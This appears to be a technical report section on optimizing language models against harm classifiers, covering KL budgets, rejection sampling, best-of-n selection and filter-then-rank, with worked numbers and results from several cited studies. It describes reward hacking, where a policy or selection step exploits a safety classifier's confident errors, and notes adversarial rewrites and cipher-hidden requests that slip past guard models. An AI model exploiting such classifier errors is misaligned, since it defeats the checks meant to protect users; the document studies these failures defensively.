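Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that nobody rated. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The training objective requires only that A and B be equally likely relative to the base policy. If the base policy gives them equal probability, a model can satisfy the objective perfectly by writing each half of the time, or by writing each 1% of the time and C, which is not in the data, the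 other 98%. In a small artificial task, they found that all three methods shifted probability to unrated responses in this way.

Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy in predicting preferences was clearly related to win rate, so developers could not rely on these usual statistics to detect a drop in quality. A developer who uses a harm classifier to label pairs of responses and then trains on them with DPO should expect the same difficulty, because the classifier's mistakes go into the labels and the training run produces no safety score to compare with human judgement.

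### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no tidy formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model the gold scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset has M comparisons, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy that stays within K nats of the base policy can then gain at most

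σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that moves K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed score by at most σ√(2K), however good the available information. At 2 nats, that is two standard deviations. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data give no reason to favour any others. The policy can at most pick the best of the roughly 2pM responses that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as √(log(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of the bound.

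A developer setting a KL budget, K, should increase it in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one gains nothing more from the data and risks optimizing the policy for the proxy's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only 0.7 more nats, and ten times as many justify 2.3. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the upper bound on the gain by only about 8%.

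The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one from scratch, because nobody can measure p directly and the result depends on it. For 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 12.6 nats if p is 100% and 8.0 nats if p is 1%. But a developer who has found the peak at 3 nats with 10,000 comparisons could use the rule to guess that 100,000 comparisons would support about 5.3 nats.

The bound levels off without falling, unlike the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Aouad and colleagues' constructions use the best estimate of the gold score that anyone could make from the data. With such a proxy, optimizing too far would neither raise nor lower the gold score. Real proxies are worse, so the rule marks roughly where gains should end, and how much the gold score falls past that point depends on the quality of the proxy.

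The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Each proxy was trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. A proxy's peak was the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy size with noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself.

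However, ln M without the square root explained 99.0%. For the smallest proxy, the results don't distinguish the two formulas, and when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, ln M did slightly better. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage. There is thus much stronger evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data than there is for either exact formula. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or collect human preferences in these experiments, and they list both as future work.

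### How far the analogy reaches harm classifiers

Nobody appears to have published a fit of any of these formulas to a harm classifier. A policy can exploit a score's errors whether the score is for quality or for safety, so the general shape should carry over, but the numbers may not.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two chat models against automated safety judges. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes/no question with a probability. They used an open guard model, Qwen3Guard, as the reference to measure hidden harm, meaning harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. When the reward was Jev's probability, hidden harm fell as a share of all responses to harmful prompts in all 11 runs, though in four of them the fall was within sampling error. It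 usually fell more slowly than the harm Jev could detect, so it made up a larger share of the remaining harm. When the reward was Jev's plain yes or no, hidden harm rose in both runs. Lee and colleagues compare only the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299, which shows whether hidden harm rose or fell in each run but is not enough to plot a curve or locate a peak.

One reason to expect a harm classifier's curve to differ from Gao's is that safety scores have a maximum. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) show that when rewards cannot exceed a maximum, the average gain is at most that maximum times √(KL/2). For a score between 0 and 1, this bound is too loose to help, because it reaches 1 at only 2 nats. The gap between the base policy's average score and the maximum is a tighter limit. If the base policy already averages 0.97, no method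 can add more than 0.03, so a score that initially rose linearly with d would have to level off almost immediately.

When outputs score near 1, selection depends on tiny differences, which may be mostly noise. The log-odds scale from the previous section spreads these scores out but adds no information about which output is safer. Aminian and colleagues study a gentler method, soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n draws at random with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the score times a constant. They find that it reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. If the constant is 10, an output with a safety score of 0.999 is only 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.98, whereas ordinary best-of-n would always choose the first over the second.

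Another difference is that most harm classifiers learn from yes/no labels, which, unlike comparisons, can't rank two good responses. If raters mark two answers about painkillers as safe, the labels don't record that one has the clearer warning about doses. The classifier may still score the answers 0.97 and 0.99, and the better score may go to the answer that looks more like its other safe examples. Yes/no labels also carry little information when harm is rare. If 5% of the examples are harmful, a label carries 0.29 bits on average, compared with up to one bit for a comparison. Developers can compensate by adding harmful examples to the training set, but they can't directly substitute the number of labels for M in the budget rule.

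Judging from the arithmetic, I think the rarity of harm is the most important difference between optimizing for harmlessness and optimizing for quality. Quality can nearly always improve a little further, and in the model of Aouad and colleagues a better response always exists, but the rate of harm can't fall below zero. If 5% of the base policy's outputs are harmful, a perfect classifier could remove them all at a KL of only 0.05 nats. At that KL, even the flawed filter in the opening section's invented example cuts harm from 5% to 2.1%. That is more than half of the possible reduction, at under 2% of the KL where the illustrative best-of-n curve peaks. Past that point, little true safety is left to gain, while the classifier's errors can do as much damage as before. The useful range is wider for prompts that attack the model. If 60% of responses to a prompt are harmful, removing them all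 takes 0.92 nats.

When harm is rare, measuring the curve also takes many human labels. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 2% at 5% significance and 80% power, people would have to label about 2,300 outputs at each of the two optimization strengths. A curve with ten points would need more than 20,000 labels.

The training data also differs. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on responses from the same policy they later optimized, so each curve starts where the proxy is most reliable. Developers usually use an existing harm classifier, which may not have been trained on any outputs from their model. Its errors could be large before optimization begins, which would mean a lower α, and the policy would need to change less before its outputs no longer resembled the classifier's training data. Labelling some of the model's own outputs and training the classifier further on them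 should help. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably doesn't apply here, because such a classifier already does much better than chance.

Finally, a gold model only stands in for human judgment. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to reflect that human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture fully. For harm, however, the stand-in judge is often another guard model, similar in size to the classifier being optimized and trained on similar data. Gao and colleagues say their synthetic results might not transfer, partly because reward models can be correlated with each other. They add that their experiments also leave out the error that arises when labellers' choices differ from what people really want.

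Lee and colleagues found that safety judges share mistakes. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, while about three would be expected if the two models' errors were independent. In a separate audit of outputs from late in training, people identified ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and no language model used as a judge caught more than one of them. The choice of reference model can also change the conclusion about a run. In one run with WildGuard as the reward, hidden harm rose significantly when measured with a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, but not when measured with Qwen3Guard. If the stand-in judge and the classifier miss the same kinds of harm, a policy can produce more of that harm while both scores improve. The measured curve will then peak later than the curve based on human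 labels, or not peak at all.

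## Filtering and rejection sampling with a harm classifier

Filtering and rejection sampling optimize a safety score less strongly than other methods because they treat every output that passes the threshold alike. If a harmful output scores 0.999 and a harmless one scores 0.95, and both pass, they are equally acceptable unless a later step, such as ranking by helpfulness, chooses between them. Harmful outputs that the classifier wrongly accepts still reach the user, and their frequency depends on the prompt as well as the classifier.

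### The procedure

When an output fails the threshold, a plain filter returns a refusal, while a rejection sampler draws again. On some prompts almost nothing passes, so the sampler needs a limit on the number of draws and a rule for what to return when it reaches that limit.

The safest rule is to return a refusal or nothing. Returning the highest-scoring rejected output, as Welbl and colleagues did after four draws, always gives the user an answer, but it shows them flagged outputs on the prompts where harm is most likely. The system can also refer doubtful cases to a person or a slower model. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested how much this can help when a guard model's confidence is reliable. Its guard model, ResponseGuard, was wrong on 17.2% of all cases, but on only 5.5% of those left after it referred the half it was least confident about.

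Many chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so the system can't wait for the end to score it. ResponseGuard can score the partial answer after every sentence. In the same tests, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete, typically after 7% of the text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and once the user has begun to read an answer, the system can't sample a replacement without the user noticing.

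### How much harm gets through

Let h be the share of the base policy's outputs on a prompt that are harmful. Let m be the miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that the classifier passes, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A share hm of all draws is harmful and passes, and a share (1 − h)(1 − f) is harmless and passes. Among accepted outputs, therefore,

residual harm = hm / ( hm + (1 − h)(1 − f) ).

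Here are two invented prompts, with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on both.

| | Ordinary prompt | Attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base harm rate | 2% | 95% |
| Harmful and passed | 0.1% | 4.75% |
| Harmless and passed | 88.2% | 4.5% |
| Acceptance rate | 88.3% | 9.25% |
| Harmful share of accepted outputs | 0.11% | 51% |
| Average draws per accepted output | 1.1 | 10.8 |

The same classifier leaves about one harmful output in 900 on the ordinary prompt and one in two on the attack prompt. The reason is easier to see in odds, where the formula becomes

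residual odds = base odds × m / (1 − f).

With these error rates, the filter divides the odds of harm by 18 on every prompt. A 2% chance of harm (odds of 1 to 49) falls to about 0.1%, but a 95% chance (odds of 19 to 1) falls only to about 51%. The result on attack prompts is probably worse, because attackers often disguise harmful content, which also raises the miss rate.

A filter can't make up for a language model that nearly always complies with attacks. A model that resisted half of them without a filter would do slightly better than this one does with the filter. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same argument about computer code. They sampled programs from language models until one passed a limited set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether the passing programs were correct. If a strong model's first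 attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model can't match the strong one, however many programs it samples.

In their experiments, programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the pattern on three coding benchmarks. The formula for residual harm predicts this even if the tests catch every model's errors equally well, because weaker models make more errors to begin with.

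### Acceptance after many rejections

Drawing more samples at a fixed threshold doesn't change the distribution of accepted outputs for a given prompt. The twentieth draw comes from the same base policy as the first and has to pass the same threshold, so an accepted twentieth draw is exactly as likely to be harmful as an accepted first draw.

However, the type of prompt is usually unknown, and rejections are evidence about it. In a hypothetical service, 1% of prompts are like the attack prompt above and the rest are like the ordinary one. The classifier rejects a draw 12% of the time on an ordinary prompt and 91% of the time on an attack prompt, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is an attack by 7.8.

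| Rejections before the first acceptance | Chance that the prompt is an attack | Chance that the accepted output is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 79% | 41% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% |

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in code. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving only the hard ones. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computing, and with a high enough penalty it was best to make no attempts.

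Showing a harmful output is often much worse than giving a harmless answer is good. If it is 100 times as bad, accepting an output is worthwhile only if its chance of being harmful is below about 1%. In the table, that threshold allows one rejection but not two.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in mathematics. Three mathematicians with doctorates judged 300 solutions that an automatic verifier had passed because their final answers matched the reference. The mathematicians did not know how many attempts each problem had needed to produce both a passing and a failing solution. When a problem had needed only two attempts, 28% of the passing solutions were wrong. The share was 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. With 100 solutions in each group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large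 for that.

Rao and colleagues also tried two language models as judges. Both found more errors as the number of attempts rose, but one found only about half as many as the mathematicians did, and the other about a quarter. A developer who used such a judge to audit a rejection sampler would see the right trend but badly underestimate its size.

A low limit on draws reduces harmful outputs while leaving few ordinary prompts unanswered. In the invented service, three draws are enough to answer 99.8% of ordinary prompts. With that limit, 0.24% of all prompts end in a harmful output, compared with 0.63% if the system keeps drawing until something passes. A filter that never redraws lowers the rate to 0.15%, but it refuses 12% of ordinary prompts. The developer could also raise the score required to pass after each rejection.

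Uneven acceptance rates can also distort measurements. Suppose people label one random output for each prompt, and the developer calculates the share of harmful outputs among those that pass. In this example the result is 0.17%, about a quarter of the true 0.63%. The estimate is too low because attack prompts rarely contribute an accepted output to the sample, whereas a rejection sampler with no limit on attempts eventually answers every prompt.

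### Redwood Research's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) measured a rejection sampler against human labels and corrected for this distortion. They chose a narrow definition of harm that people could apply quickly. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated the next one. That sentence counted as harmful if it introduced an injury to a person or animal, or made an existing injury worse than the reader would expect. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted as injuries.

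The researchers trained a 304-million-parameter classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. They counted examples that labellers were unsure about as injuries, to make the classifier more conservative. The system sampled up to 100 sentences and returned nothing if none passed the classifier.

For the test, two people labelled each of 100,033 new examples, and a third settled disagreements, which arose in 0.4% of cases. They found injuries in 2,447 examples (2.4%). At the chosen threshold, the classifier missed two of these and flagged 25.5% of the harmless examples. With these numbers, the formula gives a residual harm rate of 0.0028%.

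That calculation pools all the prompts, so its estimate could be too low. Ziegler and colleagues therefore drew 100 more sentences for a prompt to estimate its acceptance rate, and weighted its example by the inverse of that rate. If only one sentence in ten passes for a prompt, its example gets a weight of ten. The corrected estimate was 0.003%, which means the filter had reduced harm about 800-fold. The correction made little difference on this test.

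The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two failures. The reported 95% interval runs from zero to 0.007%, and the researchers think it is too narrow because their sample could easily have missed a few failures on heavily weighted prompts. A standard calculation for rare events that ignores the weights gives an upper limit near 0.01% for two failures among about 73,000 accepted examples. The researchers judged that one of the two failures clearly referred to a character's death, while the other only hinted that someone had died in a past life. Three more classifiers, trained partly on harder examples, missed two or three injuries each, too few to rank the classifiers.

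### What the strict threshold cost in quality

The researchers chose the threshold, a safety score of about 0.998, based on how filtering affected quality. People compared pairs of sentences from the unfiltered model and chose the better one. To simulate a threshold, the researchers kept only the sentences that would have passed it and calculated how often those had won. A win rate of 50% meant that filtering had no effect on quality, and a prompt with no passing sentence counted as a loss. They chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the win rate's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

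In a new comparison on 5,000 prompts, people preferred the filtered output 49.3% of the time, with a margin of 0.7 points. The system returned nothing for only four prompts, which accounts for about 0.04 points of the shortfall from 50%. Unless the shortfall was due to chance, most of it must have come from the sentences the filter selected.

During development, the researchers used KL divergence as a quicker substitute for quality ratings. An early test had shown no significant loss of quality at 0.5 nats, so they set each classifier's threshold to produce that KL and compared miss rates. Fixing the KL made the comparison fair, because otherwise a classifier could have lowered its miss rate just by flagging more outputs.

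At the final thresholds, the classifiers rejected about 30% of randomly chosen sentences but 50–60% of the sentences drawn during rejection sampling, because difficult prompts used up a large share of the draws. Rejection sampling therefore took an average of 2 to 2.5 draws per output. If the acceptance rate were the same on every prompt, a 30% rejection rate would mean an average of 1.4 draws per output and a KL of 0.36 nats from the unfiltered model.

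Ziegler and colleagues caution that other tasks may not allow such a strict threshold. A story can usually continue without an injury, so the system had many good alternatives. A chatbot that answers a question about painkillers may have fewer. If the classifier flags most answers that mention an overdose, redrawing will favour answers that leave out the overdose warning. Ziegler and colleagues also tested only single sentences, and the loss of quality might be larger if the system wrote a longer story one filtered sentence at a time.

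### Tightening the threshold

Raising the threshold discards the accepted outputs with the lowest scores. This reduces residual harm if the discarded outputs are harmful more often than the ones that remain. In other words, the miss rate has to fall by a larger proportion than the share of harmless outputs that pass. This condition always holds with a well-calibrated classifier, because outputs with lower scores are harmful more often.

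Confident errors end this benefit. Suppose 1% of harmful outputs look harmless to the classifier and get the same range of scores as harmless outputs, so no threshold can separate the two groups. In the next table, tightening the threshold quickly removes the harmful outputs that the classifier can recognise, but it removes these confident errors only as fast as it removes harmless outputs. The first row shows the classifier from the earlier example.

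| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Residual harm, ordinary prompt | Residual harm, attack prompt | Average draws, attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.11% | 51% | 11 |
| 25% | 1.2% | 0.034% | 24% | 20 |
| 50% | 0.55% | 0.022% | 17% | 33 |
| 75% | 0.25% | 0.021% | 16% | 67 |

Between the last two rows, the miss rate falls by more than half, but residual harm barely changes, because the classifier catches more harmful outputs only by rejecting more outputs of every kind. The miss rate alone therefore makes a strict threshold look better than it is. The ratio m / (1 − f) is a better measure. In this example, it can't fall below 1%, the share of harmful outputs that are confident errors.

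For Redwood's filter the ratio was 0.11%, so very few of the injuries that the language model normally wrote were confident errors. But when contractors deliberately rewrote injurious examples to get past the classifiers at their strict thresholds, they produced more than 1,300 such errors that other people confirmed as injuries. The filter worked so well partly because its language model rarely wrote anything like these examples. Prompts or training that made them more common would raise residual harm, and a stricter threshold would do little to reduce it.

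*Safety Reconstructed* argues that guard models trained to produce a one-word verdict learn shortcuts, such as reacting to a suspicious phrase without accounting for the rest of the text, which may explain their confident errors. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the request could reverse the decision. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 13.8 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for the paper's own guard model, which judges whether the whole text fits better with a "safe" or an "unsafe" label.

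Raising the threshold also doesn't make the definition of harm stricter. If a developer starts treating insults as harmful, but the classifier confidently scores them as safe, a higher threshold will mostly remove other outputs. *FlexGuard* (2026) reports that existing moderation models did substantially worse when the required strictness changed, even with a separate threshold tuned for each level. It proposes a classifier that scores the severity of the risk from 0 to 100, so that the threshold sets how severe the risk must be before the classifier flags an output.

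### Current guard models

Measurements like Redwood's are scarce for current guard models. Tests usually report one pair of error rates on a benchmark, and many use prompts instead of outputs. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models on prompts to reasoning models, the reasoning those models write out before they answer, and their final responses. One of the better-balanced guards, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of harmless ones.

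If the same error rates held for outputs, filtering with PolyGuard-8B would divide the odds of harm by about 9.5, compared with roughly 900 for Redwood's filter. This exaggerates the difference in quality between the classifiers, because Redwood's only had to recognise one narrow kind of harm in ordinary stories. *TRACE* covers many kinds of harm and includes deliberate attacks, some of which hide the request in a cipher. But chatbots face such attacks too, so Redwood's 0.003% is a poor guide to how well a chatbot's filter would work.

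Current guards also have less room for tightening if they already flag many harmless texts, because a stricter threshold can only increase that rate. *Exstill* (2026) presents a guard maker's own comparison on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The company's larger guard flagged 9.8% of them, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

Whether a developer can tolerate such rates depends on what happens after a false alarm. A plain filter refuses the user, so production guards usually run at a low false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the reasoning guard from the opening section, which kept only a tenth of its recall, would miss at least 90% of harmful items and reduce the odds of harm by less than a tenth. With a rejection sampler, a false alarm often means only one more draw, so Redwood could tolerate a rate of 25%.

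A threshold chosen on one set of texts may work very differently on another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides a case only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise refers it for review. The researchers chose a threshold at which the guard decided at least 80% of cases in their development data. Without extra training to calibrate its confidence, the guard decided only 34–42% of cases on three unfamiliar benchmarks. A rejection sampler's acceptance rate could shift just as much when a developer changes the language model or users send new kinds of prompts. The developer would then have to measure the rate again and reset both the threshold and the limit on draws.

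## Best-of-n selection with a harm classifier

Best-of-n optimizes a score harder than a filter does because even small differences between high scores affect which output it returns. Some of those differences are due to classifier error.

Developers combine best-of-n with a harm classifier in two main ways. In safety ranking, the system returns the draw with the highest safety score. In filter-then-rank, it discards draws that fail the classifier's threshold and returns the one that a separate reward model scores highest for helpfulness. Safety ranking selects directly for the classifier's errors. Filter-then-rank doesn't, but it can still return a harmful draw if that draw passes the filter and scores highest for helpfulness.

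### Ranking by the safety score

Suppose that true safety varies among the base policy's outputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the classifier adds independent error with variance 0.25. Both are normally distributed, so the score is unbounded, like the log-odds of a safety score, and its variance is 1.25. By the formula for selection on noise in the opening section, true safety makes up 1/1.25, or 80%, of the winner's score on average, and error makes up the other 20%.

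The winner's score averages √1.25 × eₙ, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 4, 16, 100 and 1,000, eₙ is 1.03, 1.77, 2.51 and 3.24.

| Draws (n) | Winner's score | True safety | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares the overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically exceeds the item's value. The curse is mild here because, although the overstatement grows with n, true safety grows four times as fast. At every n, the selected response is 89% as safe as the one a perfect classifier would choose.

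The harm rate falls much faster than average safety rises. If the least safe 5% of base outputs count as harmful, best-of-4 cuts that share to about 0.02%. Further draws mostly replace safe outputs with safer ones.

### Rare large errors and tied scores

Normally distributed errors are almost never large, but real classifiers make some confident errors. Suppose one base output in 1,000 is harmful, with a true safety of −2, but gets a higher score than any ordinary output. Best-of-n then returns one of these harmful outputs whenever its draws include one. The next table compares this case with the original model, and with a classifier that has only normally distributed errors but gives the top 10% of outputs the same maximum score.

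| Draws (n) | True safety, normal errors | With rare confident errors | With the top 10% tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | −0.20 | 1.57 |

With confident errors, average true safety peaks at about 80 draws, but the share of harmful outputs is lowest, at 0.4%, with about three draws. It rises to 1.6% at 16 draws, 10% at 100 and 63% at 1,000. A developer who wanted to avoid harm but tracked average safety would therefore draw far too many samples. The reward-model curves described earlier plot averages of this kind, so their peaks may be a poor guide to the best n for a harm classifier.

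These errors do more damage because they occur on harmful outputs. If large errors were independent of true safety, they would at worst bring the selected output's safety back to about the base model's average.

Ties for the top score limit both the benefit and the damage from drawing more outputs, because extra draws change almost nothing once the sample almost always includes a top-scoring output. If 90% of outputs share the top score, true safety can rise by only 0.17, however many the system draws. If the confident errors are among a tied top 10%, they make up only 1% of that group, so the harmful share stays near 1% even at 1,000 draws.

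This protection disappears if the scores are very close but not tied, because best-of-n still selects on tiny differences. Rounding the scores before ranking would restore the ties.

### How many draws a classifier can support

Khalaf and colleagues derive a condition for the best n. Let u be an output's rank, the share of base outputs that score lower, and let r(u) be the average true safety of outputs at that rank. At the best n,

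∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The expression is the rate at which true safety changes as n increases. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only for roughly the top 1/n of outputs, so an extra draw makes those outputs more likely and all others less likely. To judge whether 100 draws are too many, a developer therefore needs to know how safe the top-scoring 1% of outputs really are.

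Their method, HedgeTune, estimates r(u) from outputs that have both a classifier score and a true score, then solves for n. It needs no access to the language model's probabilities, and the developer only has to calibrate it once. However, the calibration sample can miss rare errors. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no confident errors, in which case HedgeTune would put no limit on n. Labelling extra outputs from the top of the ranking would make this less likely.

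In their theory, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n grows. The theory rules out more than one turning point whenever true quality is bounded, but that claim seems too broad. If true quality is r(u) = 1 + u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, where u is the fraction of possible responses that score lower, its average is 1.41 with one draw, 1.52 with three, 1.17 with 100 and 1.91 with 10,000, which implies at least two turning points. Whether there is a single peak depends on how true quality varies with the score, so a developer should check several values of n.

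In one test, a proxy score matched the true score except among the top-scoring outputs, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. These outputs made up as little as 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n, which picks among the draws at random but favours high proxy scores, achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. It did so only when the strength of this preference was well tuned, and that tuning requires true scores.

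Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a developer can guarantee from the classifier's average error alone. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on base outputs, with scores between 0 and 1. Let C be the coverage coefficient, which measures how much a better policy concentrates on responses that the base policy rarely writes. If the better policy picks evenly from the best 5% of responses, C is 20. Once n is large enough compared with C, the true quality of best-of-n falls short of the better policy's by at most a constant times

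C ln(1/ε) / n + ε √n.

The first term shrinks as n grows because the draws are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because the classifier's errors may be concentrated in a few outputs, and best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely. For example, an ε of 0.1 is consistent with the classifier scoring 1% of outputs wrong by a full point and the rest exactly right. If those errors are all overestimates and put the misjudged outputs at the top of the ranking, best-of-100 returns one of these outputs 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

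Balancing the terms makes the best n roughly proportional to ε to the power −2/3. If the classifier's error falls to an eighth, the best n is therefore about four times as large, and the guaranteed shortfall falls to about a quarter. Because the bound covers the worst case and leaves out constants, it is more useful for judging how to change n than for choosing its initial value.

Huang and colleagues also propose a sampler, InferenceTimePessimism, which would reduce the shortfall to about an eighth. It draws outputs at random, weighting each in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A separate setting limits how large the weights can grow, so extra draws make the sampler more accurate without strengthening the optimization. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then declined as n grew, but it did not decline under the new sampler. The method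 guarantees only a minimum quality, and performance above that minimum can still decline.

### Filtering first, then ranking by helpfulness

With filter-then-rank, small differences in the safety score don't affect selection once an output has passed the filter. Wachi and colleagues study this procedure, which returns nothing if no sampled output passes. They distinguish contamination, the harmful outputs that the filter wrongly accepts, from amplification, the extra probability that the ranking step gives those outputs. They show that amplification depends on how the reward model scores the best safe and best harmful outputs that passed.

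For a given prompt, let S(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a helpfulness score above t. Let H(t) be the same probability for a harmful draw. The chance that the system returns a harmful output is at least

(1 − S(t))ⁿ − (1 − S(t) − H(t))ⁿ

and at most

1 − (1 − H(t))ⁿ + (1 − H(t) − S(t))ⁿ.

The lower bound is the probability that at least one accepted harmful draw scores above t and no accepted safe draw does. In that case, the selected draw must be harmful. The upper bound comes from the reverse case, in which the selected draw must be safe. Both bounds hold for every t, so the developer can choose t separately for each to make it as tight as possible.

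Suppose no safe output scores above some threshold t, but 1% of draws are harmful, pass the filter and score above t. The chance that the selected output is harmful is then at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. If instead 5% of draws are safe, pass the filter and score above t, and only 0.01% are harmful, pass the filter and score above t, the chance with 100 draws is at most 1.6%.

Best-of-n selection can amplify harm even when both models have a low average error. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, in which the harmful one passes the filter and gets a slightly higher helpfulness score. If the base policy produces the harmful output once in 1,000 draws, both models are almost perfectly accurate on average, yet best-of-3,000 selection returns that output 95% of the time.

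In a toy problem, 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Safe outputs have a true reward of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe outputs and 1.0 on harmful ones. With one draw, 2.3% of the returned outputs are harmful. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% are harmful, and the average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20.

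Among 8,192 draws, about 3,200 are accepted safe outputs, and the best of them gets a helpfulness score of about 1.5. Only about 80 are accepted harmful outputs, but their scores vary so much more that the best gets about 2.6, which is why selection favors a harmful output. Wachi and colleagues prove that when errors have normal tails and true rewards are bounded, the selected output always comes from the group with the more variable errors once there are enough draws, even if that group is rarer and worse on average.

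With the error on harmful outputs reduced to 0.2, the rate of harmful results fell to zero by 32 draws. With an error of 0.6, the rate was 70% at 8,192 draws. Picking at random among accepted outputs kept the rate near its starting level regardless of the number of draws, so the amplification comes from ranking rather than from drawing more outputs.

### The test with Llama Guard

Wachi and colleagues then tested the procedure on 714 harmful requests from three public collections. An open chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated 256 responses to each request. Responses passed if Llama Guard 3 gave them a safety score of at least 0.95, and a reward model ranked those that passed. The stand-in judge was the HarmBench classifier, another language model, built to test whether attacks on chatbots had succeeded. The harm rates below include only requests for which at least one response passed.

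The first reward model was Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project. With Beaver, the share of selected responses that the judge rated harmful rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. Beaver's score rose too, but ratings from GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to penalize unsafe and useless answers, got worse. When the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and changed nothing else, the harmful share with 256 draws was 6.8%.

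A harmful response can win because no safe response passed the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones that did.

| With 256 draws | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmful responses passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A harmful response outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All harmful selections | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The first row is the same for both reward models because they don't affect which responses pass the classifier. The difference in harm comes entirely from how they rank the accepted responses. Beaver gave its highest scores more often to harmful responses, while Skywork gave its highest scores more often to safe ones. Drawing more responses adds candidates of both kinds, so it increases harm with a reward model like Beaver and reduces it with one like Skywork.

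The difference may arise because the reward models were trained for different purposes. Safe RLHF trains one model for helpfulness and another for harm, so Beaver is unlikely to score a polite refusal above a full answer. A reward model trained on general preferences probably gives some harmful answers lower scores because people dislike them. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Even Skywork fell well short of a ranking that chose a safe response whenever one had passed, which would have reached 1.6%. The result also doesn't show that Skywork is safe with many more draws, because harmful responses could still outrank safe ones at scores too rare to appear among 256 draws.

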